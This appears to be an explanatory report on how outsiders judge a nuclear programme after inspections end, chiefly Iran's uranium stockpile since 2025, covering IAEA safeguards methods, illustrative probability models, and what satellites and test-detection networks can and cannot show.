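# Monitoring a foreign weapons or computing programme after inspectors leave

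## What inspectors verify, and what stops when they leave

States that accept limits on their weapons often accept inspectors, who visit the places where forbidden work could happen and compare what they find with what the state has reported. These visits can end because the host expels the inspectors, the inspecting agency pulls them out, or a treaty partner suspends visits. The term "withdrawal" covers all three. After a withdrawal, other governments and the public have to judge the programme from the last verified records, satellite images, intelligence sources, and reports by UN panels, coalitions of states and independent analysts. The main cases are Iraq after 1998, North Korea since 2009 and Iran since 2021. A fourth is New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Inspections under it stopped in 2020.

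The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna founded in 1957, runs the most developed inspection system. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, every member state without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement, in which it declares its nuclear material and lets the IAEA verify the declaration. By its own count, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. No international body receives declarations of AI chips or sends inspectors to count them, so claims about how outsiders could monitor a foreign AI computing programme rest on comparison with arms control and on researchers' proposals.

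### The steps of an inspection

The state first tells the IAEA what nuclear material it holds, in what form and where, and reports every later change, such as an import, a shipment between plants or a loss. It also describes each facility on a standard questionnaire that covers the layout, the flow of material and the operator's bookkeeping. Under the original rule, a state could wait to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material entered it. Since 1992 the IAEA has asked for the design as soon as the state decides to build, a requirement known as modified Code 3.1.

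Next comes the physical count. The IAEA divides a plant into zones whose inflow, outflow and contents someone can measure. The operator takes stock of each zone, normally once a year, and inspectors check the result against the books. The safeguards glossary of the IAEA (2022) gives the sum:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Material unaccounted for (MUF) equals PB + X − Y − PE, where PB is the stock at the start of the period, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the stock at the end. Suppose a plant began the year with 500 kg of uranium, received 300 kg and shipped 250 kg. Its books show 550 kg, so if the count finds 548 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. Where the material consists of separate items, such as fuel assemblies, MUF should be zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation. A plant that handles powder, liquid or gas will almost always have some MUF, because instruments have errors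 and material sticks to the inside of pipes.

When an operator closes the balance, the IAEA expects an uncertainty (one standard deviation) of about 1% at a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel and 0.2% at an enrichment plant. One per cent of 800 kg of plutonium is 8 kg, the amount at which the IAEA cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. At a large plant, the accounts alone may not be enough to tell whether a bomb's worth is missing.

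Inspectors also need to test the operator's figures, since false books can balance. They count items and compare identification numbers, weigh containers, take radiation readings and send small samples to a laboratory. They rarely test everything, so they group similar items and pick some at random, testing enough of them to have a chosen chance of catching a fraud. If 10 drums in a store of 100 hold something other than what their labels state, an inspector who tests 7 at random has about a 53% chance of finding at least one of them. Testing 20 raises the chance to about 90%. Inspectors swab surfaces too, because stray particles in the dust can show that a plant has enriched uranium beyond the level its operator declared.

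A count only establishes what was present on the day inspectors made it, so they also seal containers and equipment and install cameras, then check the seals and recordings on their next visit. If nobody has opened or moved anything, the earlier measurement still holds and they need not repeat all of it. Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken record, kept by counts, seals and cameras, that verified material or equipment is still what and where it was. Analysts use the last verified inventory as the baseline for estimating later changes. A gap in the record is hard to repair because a new measurement shows what is in the store now, but not what somebody removed or made in the meantime.

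The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes falsifying shipping records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant for the duration of an inspection. This variety helps explain why the agency combines so many checks. Measurement can expose a dummy that a count would miss, but it cannot show that material is borrowed, because the material is genuine. To detect borrowing, inspectors need seals at the lending plant or visits to both plants at the same time.

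Inspectors also walk through the plant to check it against the design declared in the questionnaire, from construction through to dismantling. They do this because a state can misuse a declared plant without touching the declared material. For example, a reactor operator could put undeclared uranium in the core, irradiate it to produce plutonium and then remove it, while every declared fuel assembly stayed in place.

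Design papers are sensitive, and states guard them. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), inspectors who visited Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow in May 2025 mistakenly took some pages of the plant's design questionnaire back to Vienna. The IAEA returned the pages within two weeks, but Iran still withdrew its acceptance of the two inspectors involved, a decision the IAEA considered unjustified.

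A declaration tells inspectors little about a plant they have not visited. On 12 June 2025 Iran notified the IAEA of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to let inspectors in. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the IAEA cancelled the visit. More than eight months later, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) still listed the plant among Iran's declared facilities, but the agency did not know precisely where it was, whether it was operating or whether it held nuclear material.

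Everything so far concerns places the state has named. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text dates from 1997, gives the IAEA more information and wider access, mainly to look for undeclared activity. A state that applies it also reports on matters such as uranium mines, and inspectors may ask to visit locations outside the routine inspection list. The IAEA sought these powers in the 1990s after the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in states that already had safeguards agreements, including Iraq.

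### Correctness and completeness

Inspectors use these checks to judge whether a state's declaration is correct, meaning the declared material is still there in the declared amount and form, and whether it is complete, meaning the state has declared everything it should have. They can test correctness by checking items against a list and weighing them. Completeness has to be inferred from having looked where a hidden programme would probably leave traces and found none.

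The IAEA's annual findings distinguish between states where it concludes that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use and states where it can conclude this only for declared material. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, and an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 of them. For 61 others, its conclusion covered only declared material because it had not finished evaluating whether anything was undeclared. Its conclusion was also limited to declared material for a further 31 states that had a comprehensive agreement but no Protocol in force. Even the broader conclusion is a judgement that the evidence contains no sign of diversion or hidden work, and the IAEA does not claim absolute assurance.

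The IAEA lost the two kinds of assurance about Iran at different times. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1. For the next four years inspectors still visited its declared plants and counted its uranium, but they saw less of the rest of the programme. They could no longer visit some sites, including the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. A secret enrichment plant would need such machines, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) attributes the agency's inability to give any figure for Iran's current centrifuge inventory to that loss of access. The June 2025 attacks then ended verification of the declared uranium too.

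### How much material, and how often

Inspectors need to know how large a loss matters and how quickly they must notice it. The IAEA measures size in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the agency cannot rule out that a bomb could be made. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of the isotope U-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% U-235. About 28 kg of uranium contains that much U-235 at the 90% enrichment typical of weapons, compared with 125 kg at 20%. These figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they are not the minimum masses that sustain a chain reaction.

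For urgency, the IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a weapon:

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, already metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks |
| Either material inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium below 20% U-235 | 3–12 months |

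The estimates are deliberately cautious. They assume that the conversion plants exist, that engineers have tested the process and that the weapon's other components are ready, and they exclude transport and final assembly.

The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, which in practice means monthly checks. Diversion means moving declared material from peaceful use to weapons or to unknown purposes, so the agency can raise the alarm without finding a weapon or proving an intention to build one. Monthly checks make early discovery likely enough to deter diversion, but they do not guarantee a warning in time. By the IAEA's estimates, a fully prepared state that took pure uranium compounds the day after a visit could have metal parts before the next one. The IAEA reports that, in a letter of 30 July 2025, it reminded Iran of the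 one-month goal and said that verification of Iran's highly enriched uranium was already overdue.

### Withdrawals since 1998

Access has ended, wholly or in part, in seven major cases since 1998. What outsiders had left afterwards varied a great deal.

| Date | Case | Who ended access | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1998 | Iraq | UN inspectors left just before US and British air strikes; Iraq then refused to readmit them | From 2000, a yearly IAEA check of declared uranium |
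| December 2002 | North Korea | North Korea expelled the IAEA | Satellite images and intelligence |
| April 2009 | North Korea | North Korea expelled the IAEA again, after readmitting it in 2007 | Satellite images and intelligence |
| March 2020 | New START | The United States and Russia paused visits because of the pandemic | Data exchanges and notifications until 2023; each side's own satellites |
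| February 2021 | Iran | Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and other extra measures | Inspections of declared facilities |
| June 2025 | Iran | The IAEA withdrew for safety during Israeli and US attacks | Satellite images; from August, visits to undamaged sites |
| February 2026 | Iran | The IAEA stopped field work after new US and Israeli attacks | Satellite images; from June, visits to the Bushehr power plant |

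Inspectors who keep some access may be able to check known material but not look for undeclared work. In Iraq, yearly visits let the IAEA confirm that a known stock of uranium was in place but gave it no information about activity elsewhere. Under New START, the two governments kept exchanging declarations for almost three years after the visits stopped. Each could compare the other's figures with what it saw through its national technical means, the satellites and other remote sensors that a state uses to check another's compliance. In Iran, the declarations stopped along with the visits after the attacks began in June 2025. By that September, the IAEA had received no further accounting reports or updated design questionnaires.

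Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the IAEA, with Iran's agreement, halted its field work for safety reasons. By the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. Iran's law suspending cooperation followed on 2 July. Iran did not expel the inspectors, but it has since kept them away from the bombed plants. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The agency maintains that Iran cannot make cooperation conditional on the removal of threats, and that no state may suspend its safeguards agreement on its own.

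Inspectors regained some access when they returned to the Bushehr power plant in late August 2025. The IAEA reports that by the end of February 2026 they had visited 12 of the 13 declared facilities that the attacks had spared. The thirteenth was an early-stage building site with no nuclear material in it. Inspectors had not reached any of the damaged facilities, which had held the enriched uranium that worried other governments most, so a count of sites visited would have overstated how much the IAEA knew.

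Then the war resumed. The IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, told its Board of Governors in June that the agency had stopped all field work in Iran in February because of the conflict and had since managed one routine inspection, at Bushehr (IAEA, 2026). In *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, Murphy (2026) reported from the Board's November meeting that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the same meeting that the IAEA had lacked continuity of knowledge over Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half.

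## How the last verified count goes out of date: Iran's uranium

A dated accounting record lists the weight, enrichment level, chemical form and location of each container of enriched uranium. It is strong evidence because the operator is legally required to write it and inspectors check it with their own instruments. Once inspectors leave, some entries become unreliable much sooner than others. The location could be wrong by the next morning if someone moves the container to another building. The uranium in a sealed, untouched container will be practically the same in ten years, since U-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years.

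### The order of Iran's losses

The IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuges before it lost track of the uranium. Since February 2021 inspectors have been unable to verify what happens in the workshops that make, assemble and test the machines. Cameras continued to run at some of these sites for a time, but Iran kept the recordings. In June 2022 Iran had the IAEA remove the cameras and other monitoring equipment installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. Until then the agency could hope to recover the footage and work out how many centrifuges Iran had made, but the removal began a period with no footage to recover.

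Inspectors were still visiting Iran's declared plants almost daily before June 2025, according to *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (Bloomberg, in The Business Times, 2026). The uranium figures therefore stayed up to date for four years while the centrifuge figures grew older.

The Israeli and American attacks of June 2025 damaged seven plants that held declared nuclear material: the three enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, and four plants at Isfahan that converted uranium or made fuel. Inspectors have not returned to any of them. The IAEA reports that on the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied the same day that Iran must declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a safeguarded plant. Araghchi's letter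 gave the agency reason to think that the locations in its record, which ended that day, might soon be wrong, but it does not establish that Iran moved anything.

Visits to undamaged sites the following winter produced newer findings, but these soon went out of date too. In February 2026 the IAEA confirmed that, as of late December 2025, nobody was reprocessing at two facilities in Tehran. (Reprocessing is the chemical separation of plutonium or uranium from irradiated material.) It had also seen no sign of reprocessing at a Tehran laboratory on 3 November. By June 2026, the IAEA could no longer confirm whether reprocessing was under way at any of the three, because its last visits were too old. It did not report anything suspicious in the interval.

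The agency's account of the uranium changed similarly. In February the agency told its Board that it could not verify the size of the stockpile "at the affected facilities". In June it reported that it could no longer verify the size of Iran's stockpile at all.

Since war began on 28 February 2026, inspectors have reached only the Bushehr power plant, most recently in September and October, according to the Persian text of the IAEA's November report, published by the Iranian news site Tabnak as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). In those months they counted the plant's nuclear material and prepared to verify spent fuel before Iran moves it to a new dry store in 2027. The IAEA also repeatedly gave notice of inspections at the Tehran Research Reactor and the laboratory, but its inspectors did not get in. Its most current records therefore cover power-reactor fuel,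 which offers a slower route to a weapon than the highly enriched uranium that inspectors last saw in 2025.

### The estimate for 13 June 2025

The IAEA's baseline for Iran's enriched uranium is an estimate of the stockpile on the day the attacks began. Most of the material was uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which centrifuges process as a gas.

| Material | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| UF6 enriched up to 2% | 2,391.1 |
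| UF6 enriched up to 5% | 6,024.4 |
| UF6 enriched up to 20% | 184.1 |
| UF6 enriched up to 60% | 440.9 |
| Enriched uranium in other chemical forms | 834.4 |
| **Total** | **9,874.9** |

These weights are for the uranium alone. With the fluorine included, the material enriched to up to 60% would weigh about 650 kg, not counting the containers.

The IAEA based the estimate on its own earlier inspections, information that Iran had supplied and the plants' past operating records. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg baseline. The remaining 8 kg, a little under 2%, was a projection, which mattered little while inspectors could expect to return within weeks and check it.

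The IAEA repeated these figures, to the nearest 100 grams, in its reports of November 2025, February 2026 and June 2026. They are still estimates for 13 June 2025, and repeating them adds no new evidence. Retellings can easily omit that date. *Grossi* (2026), an Associated Press interview with Grossi carried in The Korea Herald, states that Iran "has" 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, ten months after anyone could last check.

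The Business Times reports that the whereabouts of 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched material are also unknown. That figure is the total for the other three grades of UF6 and excludes the 834.4 kg in other chemical forms, so adding it to the 440.9 kg does not give Iran's whole stock.

### From 440.9 kg to about ten significant quantities

News reports often state that Iran's most enriched uranium would be enough for ten bombs. The figure comes from the IAEA's yardstick of 25 kg of U-235 for one significant quantity:

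440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of U-235

264.5 kg ÷ 25 kg = 10.6 significant quantities

The first line uses 60% enrichment. The IAEA describes the material as enriched "up to" 60%, so 264.5 kg is the most U-235 it could contain.

Some U-235 would also be lost if Iran enriched the material to the 90% typical of weapons. A centrifuge plant splits its feed into a richer product and a poorer waste stream, and the waste still contains U-235. Because the plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, the amount of product follows from the three enrichment levels:

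P = F × (f − w) ÷ (p − w)

P is the weight of product and F the weight of feed, while f, p and w are the enrichment levels of the feed, product and waste. If the waste were enriched to 10%, an illustrative assumption, 440.9 kg at 60% would yield about 276 kg at 90%, containing 248 kg of U-235, or 9.9 significant quantities. With waste at 20%, the plant would finish sooner but yield only 9.1 significant quantities. "About ten" is a fair summary of either result.

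The calculation assumes that the uranium survived the attacks and that Iran can reach it. Iran would also need working centrifuges to enrich it to 90%. The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026) reports that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that the IAEA knew to be active. After enrichment, engineers would have to turn the UF6 into metal and build the other parts of a weapon. The article also reports that the IAEA had found no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

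The figure of ten is low in other respects. A significant quantity allows for losses in manufacture, so a skilled designer might need less than 25 kg of U-235 for each weapon. The calculation also leaves out the rest of the stock. The 6,024.4 kg enriched to up to 5% would contain 301 kg of U-235 if all of it were at 5%, more than the 60% material does. Iran would need much more enrichment work to turn it into weapons-grade uranium, so other governments worry less about it. That judgement depends on how many centrifuges Iran has, which the IAEA cannot estimate.

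### Why some records age faster than others

A container's location becomes uncertain first, because a truck can move it within hours. The Korea Herald describes a satellite image from 9 June 2025 of a truck carrying 18 blue containers, believed to hold highly enriched uranium, into a tunnel at Isfahan. The recorded weight and enrichment stay reliable for longer, because nobody can change the contents without opening or replacing the container. Inspectors could rely on the old measurements again if they returned to the store and found the seal intact.

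Centrifuges take longer to move and put back into use. Workers must disconnect them, transport them and install them somewhere with pipework and a reliable power supply. A list of installed machines may therefore stay roughly right for weeks or months. The number of centrifuges in the country is harder to track, because workshops can build more without inspectors seeing them, while breakdowns and bombing reduce the total.

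How outdated a count is depends on how long ago it was verified as well as how quickly the quantity changes. By November 2026 the IAEA had not verified Iran's highly enriched uranium for 17 months. The centrifuge figures change more slowly, but the agency had not verified activity at the centrifuge workshops for almost six years.

Buildings change most slowly and are the easiest to watch from a distance. New construction and repairs after heavy bombing usually take months or years. In October 2026, Grossi said he saw no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged nuclear plants (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*, 2026). Records of what happens inside buildings go out of date sooner. Early in 2026, the IAEA saw activity at some of the damaged plants, including Natanz and Fordow, but could not confirm its purpose without access.

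The list of buildings can also go out of date. Iran stopped giving the IAEA early designs in 2021, and the agency has since received none for the new reactors that Iran has publicly announced. The enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan in June 2025 is a more serious gap, because inspectors have never visited it and so have no first count to compare later ones with. In November 2026 the IAEA told member states that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), a Reuters report in Al-Monitor. Diplomats believe that the plant is in the tunnel network at Isfahan, but the IAEA has not confirmed this. Iran told the IAEA in February that the plant had come under military attack, whereas Grossi said in April that it had apparently not been hit.

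Inspectors never had a verified count of staff know-how, and they cannot seal an engineer's experience of running a centrifuge as they can seal the machine. Engineers can also teach others without transferring any material, and those who survive an attack on a plant keep their knowledge. Counting only uranium and machines can therefore overstate the setback from bombing, because a country that has already enriched uranium to 60% does not have to learn the process again.

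### Illustration 1: is the material still there?

A simple model shows how quickly confidence in a location can fall. Suppose that inspectors knew exactly where a stock was on the day they left and that, in every month since, there was a 5% chance that somebody moved it unseen. The chance that it is still in place after n months is:

(1 − 0.05)ⁿ

After 17 months, roughly the time from June 2025 to November 2026, this gives 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%. The 5% is an invented figure, not an estimate of Iran's behaviour, and the answer depends heavily on it:

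| Monthly chance of unseen movement | Still in place after 6 months | After 12 months | After 17 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 89% | 84% |
| 5% | 74% | 54% | 42% |
| 10% | 53% | 28% | 17% |

The model assumes that the risk of the uranium being moved is the same every month, which is unlikely in a war. A government that expects an attack has a strong reason to move its uranium beforehand. Afterwards, blocked entrances and closer surveillance may make movement harder. If so, most of the risk falls in the first days or weeks, and another year adds less doubt than the table implies.

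The model also treats the stock as a single object, but Iran kept its 60% uranium at more than one site. If three separate stores each had a 42% chance of being untouched, and the chances were independent, the chance that all three were untouched would be 7%. Even if some stores had been disturbed, a large part of the material could still be where inspectors last saw it.

Watching from outside can slow the loss of confidence if it would probably reveal a movement. Suppose there are 1,000 identical stores, each with a 5% monthly chance that somebody moves its contents, whether or not anyone notices. After 17 months, 418 stores are untouched and 582 are empty. If outsiders notice nine moves in ten, they miss 58, which leaves 476 stores where nobody has seen a movement. Of those, 418 are untouched, so an analyst can be 88% confident that any one of them still holds its contents. If outsiders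 notice only half the moves, they miss 291 and confidence falls to 59%. A report that nobody saw anything leave is therefore little use without an estimate of how often observers would notice a move.

### Illustration 2: how large could the stock be?

Material can also accumulate after the last count. An upper bound comes from assuming that every available machine has run at full output since then:

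largest possible stock = last count + (maximum output per month × months)

If a hidden plant could make at most 10 kg of 60% uranium a month (again an invented rate), the upper bound 17 months after the last count of 440.9 kg would be 440.9 + (10 × 17), or 610.9 kg. By the same measure as before, that is about 14.7 significant quantities instead of 10.6.

Real plants stop for repairs and lose machines, so the actual stock would normally be below the bound. It could also be below the last count, because bombing may have destroyed some uranium or Iran may have enriched some of it further. The formula does not show where the material is.

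The amount of feed also limits production. The extra 170 kg of 60% uranium would contain 102 kg of U-235. Iran's 5% stock held up to 301 kg of U-235 on 13 June 2025, so a shortage of feed would not stop the plant in this example. Adding together the largest possible stock at every enrichment level would count the same uranium twice, because each kilogram of new 60% uranium uses up several kilograms of lower-enriched material.

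For Iran, maximum output is the difficult term to estimate. Iranian officials say the country no longer enriches uranium because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. If that remains true and no other plant is working, output is zero and the bound stays at 440.9 kg however long inspectors are away. Grossi's remark that he had seen no rebuilding is consistent with this, at least for the bombed plants, but it does not cover the plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen, or any undeclared one. Nobody outside Iran can give a firm maximum for such plants without knowing how many centrifuges are available to fill them. Inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops in 2021, so an estimate of uranium in 2026 is weaker, even though they continued to count the uranium itself until 2025.

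### What probably remains at Isfahan

In March 2026 Grossi gave his most specific public estimate of where the 60% uranium was. According to The National, he said that Isfahan had held "a bit more than 200kg" at the last inspection and that the widespread assumption was that it was still there. The quantity comes from the inspectors' old records, and the assumption rests on satellite images and other sources, which have shown no movement that would indicate a transfer. Grossi also believed that some of the uranium remained at Natanz, and he said that some held outside Isfahan may have been destroyed.

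In April he called the belief that the material was still in the tunnels "our best estimate", according to the Korea Herald. Inspectors had been unable to confirm that the material, or the seals they had put on it, remained there. In terms of the first illustration, he was relying on outside observation to keep confidence high long after the last visit, so the estimate's reliability depends on how likely observers were to notice a removal.

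The starting quantity is also somewhat uncertain. Two hundred kilograms is about 45% of 440.9 kg, yet The Korea Herald also reports that the majority of Iran's highly enriched uranium was probably still at Isfahan. The truck of 9 June might explain the difference if it arrived after the last inspection. The National also reports that the IAEA tracked a convoy removing what was thought to be a substantial amount of material from Fordow shortly before the June 2025 war. Some material was evidently being moved when inspectors most needed an up-to-date list of locations.

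Later activity at the tunnels is ambiguous. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that it had observed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance and asked to check the material inside. The traffic could have come from guarding or repairing the site, or from removing uranium. As of March, Grossi had still seen nothing he considered a transfer of uranium.

Diplomats say the unvisited enrichment plant is in the same tunnel network as the store. If they are right, Iran might be able to move uranium from the store to the plant without bringing it into the open. Seeing no transfer would still suggest that the uranium was at Isfahan, but it would be weaker evidence that the uranium was still enriched to 60%. No public evidence shows that the plant has operated.

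### What the IAEA can no longer conclude

In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that, without declarations and access, it would not be able to rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. By November, Grossi had written that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material", as quoted in The Business Times.

The double negative is deliberate, because the IAEA needs current evidence to conclude that declared material remains in peaceful use, and without it the agency withholds that conclusion. A finding of diversion would require separate evidence, such as an empty store, a dummy in place of a real container, or declared uranium turning up at a secret site. Grossi reported none of these. Tabnak also noted, in its introduction to the text, that the report did not in itself prove that Iran had diverted material to weapons.

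Treating the lack of evidence for diversion as reassurance would be just as wrong, because inspectors who cannot enter a store would probably see the same thing from outside whether its contents were intact or had been secretly removed. The IAEA's Board used similar words on 12 June 2025, the day before the attacks, when it found that the agency was "not able to verify" that no diversion had taken place. At that time inspectors were still counting Iran's declared uranium, and the dispute concerned undeclared material and activities at other locations. By November 2026 the agency's doubts also covered the declared stock.

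A state might refuse to admit inspectors because it had diverted uranium, or because it expected another attack and feared that inspectors' findings would help its enemies choose targets. Some governments may regard Iran's refusal as evidence of diversion, but Iran gives the second reason. In a letter of 3 November 2026, it told the IAEA that President Trump's continuing threats against its nuclear sites had removed the conditions for normal safeguards. Iran also argued that the US State Department's offer of US$20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work might tempt inspectors to spy.

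Both explanations predict a refusal, so the refusal does little to distinguish between them. Fear of attack explains Iran's silence about the uranium less well, because Iran could tell the IAEA how much material survived without opening a damaged plant, although an exact location might help an attacker. Grossi has asked for technical and gradual steps that would allow inspectors to return. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026), the November report also called on Iran to tell the agency the status of its enrichment plants and highly enriched uranium.

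## What satellites and other remote sensors show and miss

Grossi's estimate that much of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% is still at Isfahan depends partly on how likely it is that someone would have noticed if it had been moved. The chance of detection varies with the type of sensor, how often it covers the site and what it would have to detect. A truck that may be outdoors for only an hour is easier to miss than a new building, which stays visible for years.

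### What each sensor measures

Optical satellites record reflected sunlight, as an ordinary camera does. Their resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The sharpest commercial satellites have a resolution of about 30 cm. Sentinel-2, a European mission whose images are free, has a resolution of 10 metres in its four sharpest bands, according to Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026). A truck 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide fills more than 300 pixels in the sharper image, enough to show its shape and perhaps its load, but less than a third of one Sentinel-2 pixel.

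Analysts can measure a building from above and work out its height from its shadow. If the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a wall that casts a 10-metre shadow on level ground is 10 metres high. But analysts have to infer what the building is for. Optical cameras need daylight and a clear sky, and the sharpest ones photograph only a narrow strip, so someone must decide in advance where to point them. Planet Labs, a San Francisco company, takes less sharp images but covers more ground. It has more than 200 satellites and can photograph most of the world's land once a day, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review.

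Thermal infrared sensors measure the heat that surfaces give off, by day or night, although thick cloud blocks the view. A working reactor has to shed heat, usually into water or through a cooling tower, so a warm plume beside a reactor suggests that it is running. Its power level is harder to infer because weather and the flow of cooling water also affect the plume's temperature. Thermal images also tend to be coarse. The American Landsat satellites, for example, have thermal pixels about 100 metres across. A vent 10 metres square would occupy 1% of such a pixel, so even if it were 20°C warmer than its surroundings, it would raise the pixel's average by only about 0.2°C, which normal variation in ground temperature could hide.

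Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they can work at night and through cloud. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, explains that undisturbed flat desert looks dark in a radar image, while buildings, walls and graded roads look bright. The echo depends on the shape, roughness and material of the surface, and different objects can produce similar echoes. A bright new patch might be concrete, parked vehicles or stacked steel, and an analyst usually needs an optical image to tell which. Neither radar nor optical satellites can see through a mountain.

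A long series of coarse images can be more useful than one sharp picture. In change detection, software compares two images of the same place and marks the points where the signal has changed by more than a chosen threshold. A lower threshold detects more real work but also produces more false alarms from rain or vegetation. Radar analysts can also compare the phase of the echoes, which is the point each wave has reached in its cycle when it returns. The phase shifts by a full cycle when the ground moves half a wavelength towards or away from the satellite, about 2.8 cm for Europe's Sentinel-1. These shifts can reveal ground sinking above a tunnel, although pumping out groundwater can also make the ground sink.

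### Detecting a nuclear test

Instruments thousands of kilometres away can detect a nuclear explosion even if nobody has identified the site beforehand, which is unusual among weapons activities. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but its organisation in Vienna already operates most of a planned network of 321 monitoring stations. The plan includes 170 stations that measure vibrations in the ground, 60 that measure very low-frequency sound in the air, 11 that measure sound in the oceans and 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles. About half of those 80 are also meant to detect radioactive gases.

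The arrival times of seismic waves at several stations show where and when an event happened. The pattern of the waves helps to separate explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, whereas an earthquake is a slip along a fault, so for the same strength of fast compression waves an explosion usually produces weaker waves along the surface. Analysts estimate the explosive yield from the magnitude. One widely used formula for tests in hard rock is:

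m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Here m is the magnitude of the compression waves and Y is the yield in kilotons of TNT. North Korea's test of September 2017 had a magnitude of about 6.1, which gives roughly 160 kilotons. An error of 0.2 in the magnitude would change that estimate by a factor of almost two. The right constants depend on the rock and the depth of the explosion.

Seismic waves alone do not show that an explosion was nuclear. The best confirmation from a distance is radioactive material in the air, especially xenon, a gas that can seep out of rock. A station in Canada detected xenon about two weeks after North Korea's first test, in October 2006. The monitoring network found none after the 2009 test and took almost two months to find any after the 2013 test. Reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so analysts compare the proportions of xenon isotopes and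 use weather records to trace the air back to a likely source.

The network of stations that records nuclear explosions provides no information about enrichment or stored uranium. A state can also build a weapon without testing it, as the United States did with the design it used on Hiroshima in 1945. The absence of a recorded explosion is therefore good evidence that a state has not carried out a sizeable test, but weak evidence that it has no bomb.

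### Which activities are easiest to see

An activity is easier to detect when its outward traces are large and lasting, and when few innocent activities leave the same ones. The table lists activities in rough order from easiest to hardest to detect.

| Activity | Outward trace | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Construction above ground | Foundations, walls, roads, fences | What the building is for |
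| Excavation | Tunnel entrances, heaps of spoil | Layout, depth and use of the tunnels |
| Bomb damage | Craters, collapsed roofs | Damage to equipment, especially underground |
| Reactor operation | Steam, warm water | Power level; what happens to the fuel |
| Transport | Vehicles, if an image catches them | What they carry |
| Centrifuge operation | Often only power lines and ventilation | Number of machines, output, enrichment level |
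| Contents of containers | Size, shape and number of containers | What is inside |
| Weapon design work | Usually none | Almost everything |

Satellite images show bomb damage clearly enough that the IAEA followed parts of the 2026 war from Vienna. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), commercial images on 3 March showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz. Later images showed a damaged structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. On 29 March, two days after an attack that Iran had reported, the agency observed severe damage to the heavy water plant at Khondab.

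Such images reveal much less about underground halls. In June 2025 American aircraft dropped 12 of their largest conventional bombs on Fordow and left six craters. CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* concludes that two bombs hit each spot, which is a strong inference because the craters can be counted and the number of bombs is known. Reports put the hall at least 80 metres down and the bombs' reach at about 60 metres. CSIS argues that ventilation shafts carried the blast the rest of the way, which is plausible, but the craters cannot show what the blast did to the centrifuges.

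A working centrifuge plant is hard to detect because it needs no tall chimney and gives off little heat compared with a reactor. It can occupy a hall that looks like a warehouse or a light factory. Outside analysts have disagreed for years about whether Kangson, a site near Pyongyang, is such a plant. Weapon design is even harder to detect because much of it happens at desks and on computers.

### Isfahan

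Analysts can add a lot to what a satellite image shows. The image of 9 June 2025 shows a truck and 18 blue containers at an Isfahan tunnel. The conclusion that the truck was going in rather than coming out is partly an inference, because a still image records only one moment. The belief that the containers held highly enriched uranium also relies on context, chiefly the IAEA's knowledge that Iran kept such uranium in those tunnels.

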